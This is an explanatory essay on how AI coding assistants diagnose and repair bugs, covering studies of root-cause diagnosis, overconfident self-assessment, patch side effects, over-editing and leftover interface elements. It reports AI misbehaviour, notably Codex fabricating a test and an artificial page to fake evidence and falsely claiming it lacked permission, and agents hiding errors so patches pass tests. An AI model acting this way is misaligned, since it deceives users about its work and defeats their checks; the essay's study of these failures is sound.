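An assistant that lacks a fact can look for it, ask the user, or guess. GPT-4.1 looked when it wrote code to print the column names. GPT-5 guessed the row numbers, and its answer did not mark them as guesses. When scoring gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, a model scores better by guessing, and some product instructions discourage asking questions. Models are also poor at telling their good repairs from their bad ones, so an assistant's confidence is weak evidence that its patch works.

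### The steps before the edit

A careful programmer reproduces the failure, locates the fault, explains how the fault leads to the failure, and only then changes the code. For the invoice, they would run the program on the supplier's file until the `KeyError` appears, then trace the lamp back to the import step. The explanation is a stray space after the price, which anyone can test by deleting the space and running the program again. Knowing this also helps the programmer choose a repair and a good test for it.

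The harmful fix requires none of these four steps, because the traceback shows the failing line and the patch only wraps that line in `try` and `except`. In a plain chat, the model can't run the program, but it can still request the failing row or suggest where the price might have gone missing. An agent can carry out all four steps. Running the program after the edit doesn't make up for skipping them, because the harmful version also runs without an error.

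### Checking the model's account of the bug

You can't tell from a patch alone whether the model understood the bug. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked three models for claims that could be checked by running code. It used 832 bugs from Defects4J, the same collection of Java bugs used in the study of copied bugs. The models had no tools and gave one answer per prompt.

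In one set-up, the model had to pick out the tests that fail because of the bug. In another, it received the failing tests and had to predict which lines of the program they execute. In a third, it had to write new tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' repaired version. The model also had to produce a patch in each set-up.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
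|---|---|---|---|
| Identified exactly the right failing tests | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| New tests that were valid | 31% | 35% | 48% |
| Patches that passed, with only the faulty functions in the prompt | 21% | 21% | 26% |
| Patches that passed, when the model wrote the patch and then new tests | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Patches that passed, when the model predicted the executed lines and then wrote the patch | 37% | 48% | 56% |

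Passing patches often came with false evidence, since 45.7% to 67.7% of the new tests that accompanied them were invalid, depending on the model. The models probably misunderstood the bug less often than that. About a third of the 185 faulty tests that the researchers examined by hand didn't compile, and a model can understand a bug but still get a project's test format wrong.

Other errors are better evidence of how well the model understood the bug. In 46 of the 185, the test left out the condition that triggers the bug. One bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, appears when the program compares an object with itself, but Claude's test only made comparisons involving empty values, which already worked. In nine more, the test passed on the model's own patch and failed on the developers' repair, so the patch and the test contained the same mistake. A test that expects the invoice to total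 50 would have this problem, and it would look like independent support for the harmful fix.

Cai and colleagues also inspected 812 of the patches and found faults in 72.7%. Of the faulty patches, nearly half changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug, and about one in six passed every test. For example, a charting library crashed when a program copied an empty data series. Claude added a special case for empty series, which stopped the crash, while the developers replaced the copying method. The researchers judged patches against the developers' repairs, so they may have counted some valid alternatives as faults.

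The last two rows of the table roughly test whether diagnosis should come first. In both set-ups, the model received the faulty functions and the failing tests. All three models did better when they traced the execution before writing the patch, by 2 percentage points for Claude, 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and 9 for GPT-5. The comparison is imperfect because the models had different extra work in each set-up, and writing new tests may have distracted them more than tracing did. Cai and colleagues claim only that accurate accounts and successful repairs tend to occur together.

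### Does diagnosis first produce better repairs?

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) compares an agent that gathers evidence before editing with OpenAI's general-purpose Codex. The first agent, Kumushi, starts from an input that crashes a program. It spends up to 12 hours generating variants that also cause a crash, records which functions run each time, and adds functions connected to the crash in the code. It ranks these functions and gives the top 20 to the model, along with guidelines for good fixes. Codex received the crashing input, the tests and the code, and had to find the cause itself. Both agents used GPT-5.2.

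The benchmark contained 178 security faults in C and C++ programs. A patch counted as plausible if it compiled, stopped the original crash, passed the project's tests and survived another 12 hours of testing with generated inputs. Reviewers experienced in security research then judged whether each plausible patch repaired the root cause, without knowing which agent had written it.

| | Kumushi | Codex |
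|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 152 | 153 |
| Repaired the root cause | 129 (85%) | 119 (78%) |
| Treated only the symptom | 23 (15%) | 34 (22%) |
| Contained unrelated changes | 28% | 22% |
| Average cost per bug | $4.02 | $0.86 |

The two agents did almost equally well on the automatic checks, and the difference in their root-cause repairs was not statistically significant by itself. The difference was clearer when reviewers compared patches directly. For the 144 bugs where both agents had a plausible patch, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called the rest equivalent. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

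Diagnosis may explain only part of Kumushi's advantage over Codex. Kumushi also had the guidelines for good fixes, which Codex lacked, and used almost five times as many tokens. Giving Codex only the ranked functions, or only the guidelines, would separate these effects.

The 22% figure for Codex matters more for the question of harmful fixes. It is the share of plausible patches, meaning those that passed every automatic check, that still left the underlying fault in place. The most common kind of these patches added a guard where the program crashed. Memory faults in C are a special case, so the share could be quite different for a crash in a Python script, but it is a measured rate for a general coding agent.

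Finding the cause of a bug doesn't guarantee a good repair. In libsndfile, a library for audio files, a malformed file could state a block size that didn't fit the decoder's layout, which made the decoder write past the end of its buffer. While exploring the code, Codex stated the right check, that the size must divide evenly. After reading more of the surrounding functions, it dropped that check and put limits on the individual writes instead. Kumushi's fix rejected the bad size when the program first read it.

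In another case, Codex did better than Kumushi because it improvised. A crash in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, came from a compiler mistake far from where the program failed. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed that one was a byte out of place, and traced the crash to the compiler mistake. Kumushi's prepared evidence didn't link the crash to the compiler, so Kumushi added a check where the program crashed.

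*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also compared specialised and general agents. Claude Code, a general agent, repaired 16 of 19 security faults in Java projects, while the best specialised system repaired 13. That system ran on GPT-5, so the model may account for part of the gap. Every system also received the code change that had introduced the fault, which removed much of the need to search. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, the same kind of check that failed to distinguish Kumushi from Codex.

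### A correct diagnosis and three poor fixes

In an article on the htmx website, the maintainer of hyperscript, a small language for web pages, describes an ordinary bug report. Hyperscript's `fetch` command loads data from an address, and adding `as JSON` after the address converts the response. After an update, hyperscript tried to convert the address instead. Claude found the cause within minutes. The maintainer had made the `fetch` and `go` commands share the code that reads an address, and that code now treated `as JSON` as part of the address.

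The repair took much longer. Claude first proposed reading the address as plain text where possible. This would have fixed the reported line, but not `fetch $url as JSON`, where the address is in a variable. It then proposed a new setting to switch conversions off while the program reads an address. The maintainer pointed out that hyperscript already had a way to reserve a word for a command. Claude used it, but in the shared code, where it would also have blocked valid conversions after `go`. The maintainer wrote the final version himself and applied it only to `fetch`.

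Claude followed every step up to the explanation but didn't check the change against it. If the fault is that the shared code accepts too much, a repair that covers only plain text can't be complete. The maintainer recognised this because he knew the parser, and he thinks a developer who didn't know it could easily have accepted the first or second proposal.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, a student should always write something. They propose instead giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner announces.

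If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. When t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. When t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Suppose a model has only the traceback from the invoice program, and there is a 30% chance that a missing price really should count as zero. At t = 0, a patch that uses zero scores 0.3 on average, while asking the user scores 0. At t = 0.75, the patch averages (0.3 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1.8, so the model should ask. A patch with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.2, so it would still be worth offering. Cursor's simplified reward for its Tab feature follows the same rule with t = 0.25, because a rejected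 suggestion loses a third of the points that an accepted one gains.

Coding benchmarks mostly use t = 0. They count the programs that pass, and Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* that this kind of grading gives no credit for abstaining.

The formula explains why a model would offer a guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know the cause, but not why an agent would guess before investigating. If printing the supplier's row raised the chance of a correct repair from 30% to 90%, the expected score at t = 0 would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, so even this scoring favours diagnosis. Something else must discourage or prevent investigation, such as a penalty for long answers or a chat with no tools.

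A penalty also works only on mistakes that the grader detects. If the harmful invoice fix passes the tests, it scores 1 at any value of t.

### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

To follow a rule like this, a model must estimate its chance of success fairly accurately. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. In 2024, Spiess and colleagues found that the code models they tested were mostly poorly calibrated without further adjustment. Later work has found the same problem in much stronger models.

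In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult tasks from real projects to agents based on three models. A second agent on the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
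| Chance of rating a random success above a random failure | 58% | 51% | 55% |

A coin toss would score 50% in the last row. The estimates were therefore too high and of little use for telling which patches worked. The reviewing agents could read the project but not run any code, so an agent that runs the tests should do somewhat better.

Announcing a penalty for wrong answers wouldn't help much with estimates like these. Gemini's average estimate was above the 75% threshold. If it submitted all 100 patches at t = 0.75, it would gain 22 points for the correct ones and lose 234 for the others, while submitting none would score zero.

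Seeing a finished patch seems to make the problem worse. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before any patch was written, an agent in the study, running GPT-5.2-Codex or a similar model, estimated a 45% chance of success and listed the main risk as not having the exact name of a setting in another program. The estimate made after reading a tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

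Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failing patches that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue loads. In the ordinary review, the agent gave the patch 85%. When told to look for bugs, it found a later function that would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

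For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so the model became no better at spotting failures. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing patches, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude's doubts during a task were also a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve. A user who watches an agent's progress messages for hesitation would therefore learn very little.

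Another possible signal is the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 measures of a model's output, most of them based on these probabilities, on four small open models. The best measure for each model and benchmark rated a random failing program as riskier than a random passing one only 60% to 70% of the time, and no measure was best for every model and benchmark. In one example, programs had to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The model wrote one program that compared every pair and another that compared only neighbours, with similar confidence in both.

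The line `total = total + 0` is ordinary Python after `except KeyError:`, and its probability has little to do with the price of a lamp. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also finds a substantial mismatch between confidence and correctness in code models, and no measure that is reliable across tasks and models.

Prompting the small models to abstain didn't reliably make them hold back incorrect programs. Extra training to follow instructions sometimes raised a model's confidence in failing programs without making it better at recognising them. Rathnasuriya and Yang did find that the models' internal activity differed between passing and failing programs, which suggests that a model may hold some information about its mistakes that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They call this result exploratory, and models this small may be a poor guide to those in commercial assistants.

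### Instructions to keep going

Some of the pressure to finish comes from the product. OpenAI's recommended prompt for its Codex models contains the phrase "bias to action" twice. It tells the model to complete the task within the current turn where feasible and not to "stop at analysis or partial fixes". Under that instruction, a reply that reports where the lamp's price disappears but doesn't change the code looks unfinished.

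The prompt lets the model ask a question if it is blocked, and tells it to stop and summarise if it keeps rereading the same files without progress. But an overconfident model will rarely conclude that it is blocked.

OpenAI's guide also says the company tuned the prompt on internal tests whose criteria included "bias for action". It advises developers to turn up the model's autonomy for such tests, but says more clarification may be desirable in actual use. A prompt that scores well in tests where nobody can answer questions may therefore work less well for real users.

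*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, a May 2026 paper cited in an article from the publisher O'Reilly, more directly measured the tendency to act. It gave agents 200 coding tasks in which the right response was to change nothing, and they made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. According to the article, agents would choose to do nothing only when the instructions presented it as a way to succeed. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 cheated far less when given a formal way to stop.

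The developer who wrote the article similarly found that when Claude offered a choice of next steps, every option was some form of action and none was to wait. Asked why, Claude replied that it had put pressure on itself. The developer rightly distrusts this answer, because a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour that is unrelated to the real cause. A standing instruction to end finished work without proposing more seemed to help, though this is one person's impression.

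### When the evidence is invented too

A user who doubts a fix can ask for proof, but the proof may be another guess. Dan Luu, a programmer who has written at length about testing, gives an example in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2025, he asked Codex to find which change between two given dates had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named a change made after the later date, which couldn't be right. After Luu rejected it, Codex named one or two more that were obviously wrong, then one that looked plausible.

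Luu asked Codex to prove or disprove this last answer. It replied that it had written a test and confirmed the result. He then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex claimed it lacked permission, which Luu says was false, and offered a video from a different setup. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, he found Codex had built an artificial page that imitated the bug.

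Each of these replies supplied what the latest message had asked for, first a culprit, then a confirmation, then a video. None of them reported that the search had failed. The case shows that asking "are you sure?" can lead a model to offer more evidence even when it has found no new information. It doesn't show whether training, the prompt or something else caused this behavior, or how often it happens.

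Luu still uses agents and now has several of them check each claimed bug independently. He reports that this substantially reduces false alarms, particularly when some agents are told to take a contrary view. Having the agents produce a video also seems to help somewhat, even if it isn't reviewed, and having them check the video or the test code behind it helps further. In the 2025 case, the video was convincing, and only running the real program exposed the fabrication.

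## Can the model judge what else its change will affect?

A patch can fix the reported bug and break something else. On one well-known benchmark, about one in thirteen passing patches failed other tests already in the project. Models can accurately describe a particular side effect when asked about it, but they seldom mention side effects unasked. It isn't clear whether they lack the judgement or just don't apply it, partly because the questions in the best-known experiment contained much of the answer.

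### One function, five callers

Suppose a shop's program has a small function that turns text into a date:

```python
def read_date(text):
    return date.fromisoformat(text)
```

If Python can't read the text as a date, it raises an exception called `ValueError`. Five parts of the program call this function. One of them, the sales report, crashes whenever somebody leaves its date box empty. The shop's owner pastes in the error, and the assistant changes the function:

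```python
def read_date(text):
    try:
        return date.fromisoformat(text)
    except ValueError:
        return date.today()
```

The report now opens with today's sales, which is what most people would expect from an empty box. But the other four parts relied on the exception:

| Part of the program | Unreadable date, before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sales report | Crashes | Shows today's sales |
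| Sign-up form | Asks the customer to retype their date of birth | Stores a customer born today |
| Supplier invoices | Sets the invoice aside for a clerk | Stores today as the invoice date, so the shop pays late |
| Warranty register | Sends the form back to the customer | Starts the warranty today |
| Stock import | Skips the batch and logs a warning | Stores today as the expiry date, so staff throw away good stock |

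Nobody edited the code of those four parts, and none of them crashes. A search for `read_date` would have listed all five calls. Next to four of them, the assistant would have found an `except ValueError` with a deliberate response to a bad date. The exception is therefore part of what the function promises, and the decision about an empty box belongs in the report:

```python
day = read_date(text) if text else date.today()
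```

The search takes one command, although it would miss a caller in another project that the assistant can't see.

### What benchmarks check

Benchmarks check for side effects with two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty program and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the repair and must still pass afterward, so they catch regressions. For the shop, a fail-to-pass test would open the sales report with an empty box, and a pass-to-pass test might sign up a customer.

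A pass-to-pass test can catch damage only to the behaviour it exercises. If the sign-up test uses a valid date of birth, it still passes after the harmful fix. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, a gap that Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. If the developers had changed only the sales report's test file, SWE-bench would not run the sign-up form's tests, even if one of them tried a bad date.

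Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on the patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks. They ignored failures that concerned only coding style and reran the relevant tests to exclude unreliable ones.

They also built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences that the existing tests miss. It identifies functions that the agent's patch affects, gives a language model both that patch and the developers' fix, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other.

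| Agent | Patches that passed the benchmark | Failed another of the project's tests | Behaved differently from the developers' fix in a PatchDiff test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |

Across the three agents, 7.8% of the passing patches failed another test and 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix. The test failures are firmer evidence of regressions, because the developers' fix passed the same tests, while a difference in behaviour may be harmless. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behaviour.

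Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test in the project, so running the full test suite would have caught only the other half.

Eleven of the 22 did what the issue asked but broke something else. One concerned SymPy, an algebra library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy rejected ordinary points too, because its check wrongly identified them as imaginary. The developers corrected the check. The agent made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off, so ordinary points worked again but imaginary ones were accepted too. Skipping the check is also a case of error suppression.

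Agents were more likely to do too much than too little. Of the 77 divergent patches, 21 differed because the agent had added something the developers had not, often a check or special handling for unusual inputs. Only four differed because the agent had left something out.

The study can't show whether agents cause more regressions than people do, because it uses the developers' fixes as the standard. The agents it tested also date from early 2025 or earlier.

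In March 2026, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba published SWE-CI, a benchmark that tests agents over a longer period. It has 100 tasks, each covering an average of 71 successive changes to a real project, according to *AI agents don't fail at code, they fail at learning*. Engineer's Codex, a software engineering newsletter, reports that most of the 18 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without a regression, while Claude Opus models did so on more than half.

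*AI agents don't fail at code, they fail at learning* interprets this as agents breaking something in three out of four fixes, but the rate covers a whole task, with many rounds of changes. If each task had 20 rounds, each with an independent 6.7% chance of a regression, 25% of tasks would finish without one. A low score over a long task can therefore result from a fairly modest risk per change, though a project that accepts 20 such changes still ends up with the regressions.

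### Larger edits than the bug needs

An edit that goes beyond the request can cause side effects in more places. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured such edits in *When Models Edit Too Much* by planting small faults in 400 short Python functions. They therefore knew the smallest repair for each fault, which was a one-token change in half of the tasks.

Their main measure counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the faulty function into the model's version, then divides by the length of the longer version. It then subtracts the same figure for the smallest repair. If a 100-token function has one wrong token, the smallest repair scores 0.01. A model that replaces 20 tokens scores 0.20, so its excess is 0.19. Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195.

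The models differed a good deal. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort repaired 82% of the functions, with an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. In one task that could be fixed by changing a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing numbers. Its version and the one-line repair passed the same five tests. Newer models weren't consistently more restrained than the ones they replaced, and more reasoning helped some models but not others.

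Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs with especially large edits. GPT-5.5 devised the categories, and a repair could belong to several. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and about 63% rewrote how the function processes its data. Roughly 35% changed what the function returns or does to other data, the kind of change most likely to break code that calls the function. A reviewer also checked 100 large edits without knowing which model had made them. Of those that could be classified, 82% were unnecessary and the rest were valid alternative repairs.

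The size of an edit is still a poor guide to its consequences. The harmful date fix adds only three lines but affects four other parts of the program. A model could also completely rewrite the inside of `read_date` without changing what any caller receives. The study used isolated functions, so it had no callers to break. Not everyone wants the smallest possible change, either. In a Hacker News thread, *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, one programmer complains that agents often preserve code they should have changed.

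When the request also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations. For GPT-5.5 with high effort, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The models also repaired more functions, by 2.3 percentage points on average, so they evidently hadn't needed the larger edits to get the code working.

Training can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning and tested it on types of fault absent from its training. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the average excess was 0.189. When the reward also penalized excess edits, the average excess fell to 0.050, and the model repaired 78% of the functions, up from 74%. Training a small set of added weights worked almost as well as retraining the whole model, so the researchers described minimal editing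 as more a preference than a new skill.

### Curtail's count of unintended changes

The software company Curtail has tested far more models. It sells ReGrade, which records requests to a web service, replays them against a new version and reports what changed. Curtail's *AI coding hallucinations* (2026), updated in November, covers 88 models from 24 laboratories. It uses "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to mean any unrequested change to working code.

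Each agent worked on a Python program with 18 planted bugs. Afterwards, Curtail replayed requests against the patched program and counted changes in behaviour outside those bugs. It removed the agent's edits one at a time to find which edit caused each change, so a mistake that showed up in nine places counted once. By that rule, the date fix would count as one unintended change, although it affects four callers.

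These are the results without ReGrade for five of the ten models that fixed the most bugs. The last column gives the number of unintended changes per bug fixed.

| Model | Bugs fixed, out of 18 | Unintended changes per trial | Unintended changes per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 7.27 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.1 | 5.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.7 | 2.70 | 0.21 |
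| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7 | 1.67 | 0.13 |

Astra fixed the most bugs and also made the most unintended changes, so greater skill at repair didn't bring greater restraint here.

The ten leading models averaged about 3.5 unintended changes per trial, and each trial included about 13 successful repairs. These figures don't support the French trade site ChannelNews's report that agents change about four other things for every bug they fix. The site may have mistaken a count per trial for a count per bug.

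Even the corrected rate may not apply to an ordinary request. Curtail's *More bugs fixed* (2026) explains that the agents knew which eight files to inspect but couldn't read the original, working version and had to find the bugs themselves. An agent doing this will probably edit anything that looks suspicious, and a wrong guess counts as an unintended change. Someone who pastes in one error message gives the agent a much narrower task.

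Curtail's main claim is that ReGrade cut unintended changes by more than 86% for the typical model. The comparison favours ReGrade because its report gives the agent much of the answer. The report describes how the program's behaviour differs from the original version's, and Curtail scores the patch against that same behaviour. In an earlier experiment with five models, the report raised the average number of bugs fixed by about eight, while irrelevant text of the same length barely changed it. So the information helps, but the result is little evidence of whether models can foresee side effects without it.

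Curtail has a commercial interest in these results. Its *AI-Generated Code Safety and Security*, which summarizes an earlier study of 17 models done with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, discloses that Curtail paid for that study and employs its corresponding authors. It also says that the benchmark, trial data and analysis scripts are public, so others can check them. Curtail reports that in many earlier trials, its software didn't preserve a model's reasoning between tool calls. This could have affected the larger comparison, but the company hasn't established what difference it made.

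In a separate experiment, Curtail found that 191 of 548 patches (35%) passed every functional test but changed the program's behaviour. This is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%, although the tasks were different. Curtail describes all 191 as having broken something, but Wang and colleagues' undecided cases give reason to doubt that every change in behaviour is a fault.

### Asking the model what could go wrong

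If a model can predict a side effect when asked, ignorance can't explain why it didn't mention the effect earlier. *The Bug That Shipped* (KatanaLarp, 2026), an article in the author's newsletter, describes an experiment in which five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it in the same session. The article reports more than 3,700 trials.

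Each task involved a failure that appears only when the code runs under real conditions. In one task, the models wrote a function to copy a database table into a file, but it loaded the entire table into memory first. A model reviewing the function praised it for reading the rows gradually, although the function did not do this. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the models calculated that the data would take up about 500 GB, predicted that the program would run out of memory and recommended the right fix.

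Overall, when asked for an open-ended review, the models found failures that depend on how the code is deployed only 13% of the time, but they found them every time when asked the direct question. The same open-ended reviews caught ordinary coding mistakes fairly reliably. Results varied by task. When the missing precaution was a random delay that keeps thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment, the models noticed it in 4% to 63% of reviews. When the danger was that two copies of a program would both run the same scheduled job, four of the five models never noticed it, and the fifth noticed it in 8% of reviews.

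The article's opening describes the direct question as "what could break in production", but the questions it quotes are far more specific: what happens if 1,000 clients connect at once, if two copies of the program run together, or if the table has 500 million rows. Each question supplies the condition that causes the failure, so the model only has to work out the consequence. A large part of a reviewer's job is finding the right condition among all the possible ones. KatanaLarp acknowledges that a targeted question will always find more than an open one, but still concludes that the models knew about the failures all along.

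The specific questions also tell the model that the program has to handle heavy use. Without that information, it may be reasonable for the model not to mention the problems heavy use causes, since, as KatanaLarp notes, a side project with ten users won't have them. A fairer open review would have told the model that the code was for a busy online shop, but not what might go wrong.

A perfect score on the direct questions is also less impressive without a test for false alarms. Someone who asks what happens with 1,000 clients seems to expect trouble, so a model might predict trouble whatever the code looks like. The article doesn't report asking the same questions about code that already had the right precautions. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex judged both good and bad patches less favorably when told to look for bugs, which gives some reason for concern.

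The experiment shows that the models could explain these failures, but not that they could have found them on their own or would have written better code if asked to be careful.

### Lack of judgement or lack of a prompt?

Zhu and colleagues' instruction is better evidence of unused ability because it contained no information about the bug. It was a general request to preserve the code, and it reduced excess edits by a third, so the models could have made smaller repairs but didn't treat this as part of the task. But about two thirds of the excess remained, and the lack of a request can't easily explain all of it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, models added precautions even when the project plainly stated a fact that made them unnecessary, which looks more like poor judgement.

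Agents may also adapt their work to what will be checked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two Copilot agents rebuild a data table in a different web framework. They conclude, in the subtitle of *Building to the Test*, that agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". If the same is true of side effects, a test that signs up a customer with an unreadable date of birth would protect the shop better than asking the agent to be careful.

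Some of the disagreement comes from using "judgement" in two senses. A model that can explain why the sign-up form needs the exception understands the program in one sense, but if it doesn't check the form unprompted, it lacks something people expect of an experienced programmer. KatanaLarp compares such a model to an expert witness who answers questions accurately but doesn't volunteer information.

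An experiment with shared functions could separate the possibilities. Every agent would get the same bug reports and have access to all the callers, and hidden tests would check how each caller behaves afterwards. Only the wording of the request would vary:

| Added to the bug report | What a large fall in regressions would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Don't break anything else." | The model can find and weigh side effects but doesn't do so by default |
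| "Before editing, list every caller and what it does if this function fails." | The model can weigh side effects once it has a method for finding them |
| "The sign-up form relies on this exception." | The model can use the fact but doesn't find it |

If agents still broke the sign-up form after reading the last sentence, they would lack judgement in the stronger sense. It would also help to record which files each agent opened, because reading the sign-up form and breaking it anyway is a different mistake from never opening it. Some tasks should require a change to the shared function. Otherwise, a model that never edited shared code would get a perfect score.

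KatanaLarp's direct questions resemble the last row. Zhu and colleagues' instruction resembles the first, although it concerned the size of edits, not their effect on callers. None of the experiments here included the request in the middle row. It would be the most useful to test, because a programmer could add it to any repair request without knowing what might break.

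## Why do fixes leave unwanted elements on the screen?

A banner, spinner or button stays on a web page until some code removes it or the page reloads. A fix that adds one therefore also needs code to remove it, which is easy to leave out. None of the studies cited here measures how often assistants leave it out, so this explanation is based on how interfaces work and a few reported cases. Researchers have tested a related question, whether models repair interfaces better when they can see them, with mixed results.

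### State and display

A program's state is the information it holds at a given moment, such as the text of a note and whether the last attempt to save it failed. The display is what the browser draws. The browser keeps a record of every element on the page and keeps drawing each one until the record changes. When the state changes, the display stays the same unless some code updates it.

Suppose the user of a note-taking page complains that saving sometimes fails without any warning. An assistant proposes this fix, in JavaScript, where `catch` does the job of Python's `except`:

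```javascript
async function save(note) {
  try {
    await sendToServer(note);
  } catch (error) {
    const banner = document.createElement("div");
    banner.className = "save-warning";
    banner.textContent = "Your note was not saved.";
    document.body.append(banner);
  }
}
```

This code correctly reports each failure, but it adds a new banner every time and never removes the old ones. If saving a note fails three times and then works, the page still shows three warnings.

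A better version puts one hidden banner in the page from the start and decides after each attempt whether to show it:

```javascript
const banner = document.querySelector(".save-warning");
let saveFailed = false;

async function save(note) {
  try {
    await sendToServer(note);
    saveFailed = false;
  } catch (error) {
    saveFailed = true;
  }
  banner.hidden = !saveFailed;
}
```

| Attempt to save | Banners with the appending version | Banners with the version drawn from state |
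|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | 2 | 1 |
| Fails | 3 | 1 |
| Succeeds | 3 | 0 |

A natural repair for the appending version is to find the banner with `querySelector` after a successful save and remove it. This would leave two of the three banners on the screen, because `querySelector` returns only the first match. In the other version, if the user presses Save twice and the first request is slow, that request may fail after the second has succeeded, and the warning will appear over a saved note.

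Many websites use a framework such as React, which automatically redraws the page from the state. With these frameworks, programmers seldom remove elements by hand, but they still have to set `saveFailed` back to false. DAPLab found that agents struggled to work out what state an application should store, and often mishandled state that several parts of the interface share.

An ordinary test would probably miss the leftover banners, because a test that makes one save fail and looks for a warning passes with both versions. To distinguish the two versions, the test would then have to run a successful save and check that no warning remains.

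### The journal app

Hiding an error can also leave an unwanted element on the screen, such as the stuck message in DAPLab's journal app. The user clicks "Generate AI Summary", the page displays "Generating…", and the request fails on the server. The agent's code catches the error and records it in the developer console, a panel for programmers, but does not update the page, so "Generating…" stays on the screen and the user keeps waiting.

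DAPLab does not print the code, but a short version might look like this:

```javascript
async function summarise(entry) {
  label.textContent = "Generating…";
  try {
    label.textContent = await requestSummary(entry);
  } catch (error) {
    console.error(error);
  }
}
```

When a summary arrives, it replaces the message, but a failure leaves the message on the screen. The agent should have replaced it in the `catch` block, but used the block only to hide the error. Deleting the block would not remove the message, because browsers also send uncaught errors to the console and leave the page unchanged. The code has to display a failure message or pass the error to another part of the program that will.

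The suppressed error also makes the next repair harder, because the user has no error message to paste and can only report that the app is stuck. An assistant might respond by hiding the "Generating…" label after ten seconds, but the app would still not produce a summary. If the real cause were a placeholder access key, as in DAPLab's other journal example, no change to the label could fix the problem.

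DAPLab attributes this to a gap between what users see and the code agents work from. It says agents often fail at requests to move a button, resize a component or align items because they cannot see the interface. That explanation is plausible, but DAPLab did not compare agents that could see the page with agents that could not. DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026), the introduction to the same research, ranks error handling among the most serious and common problems but gives no counts, so we can't tell how many of those failures left something on the screen.

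### Other ways an element can outlast its purpose

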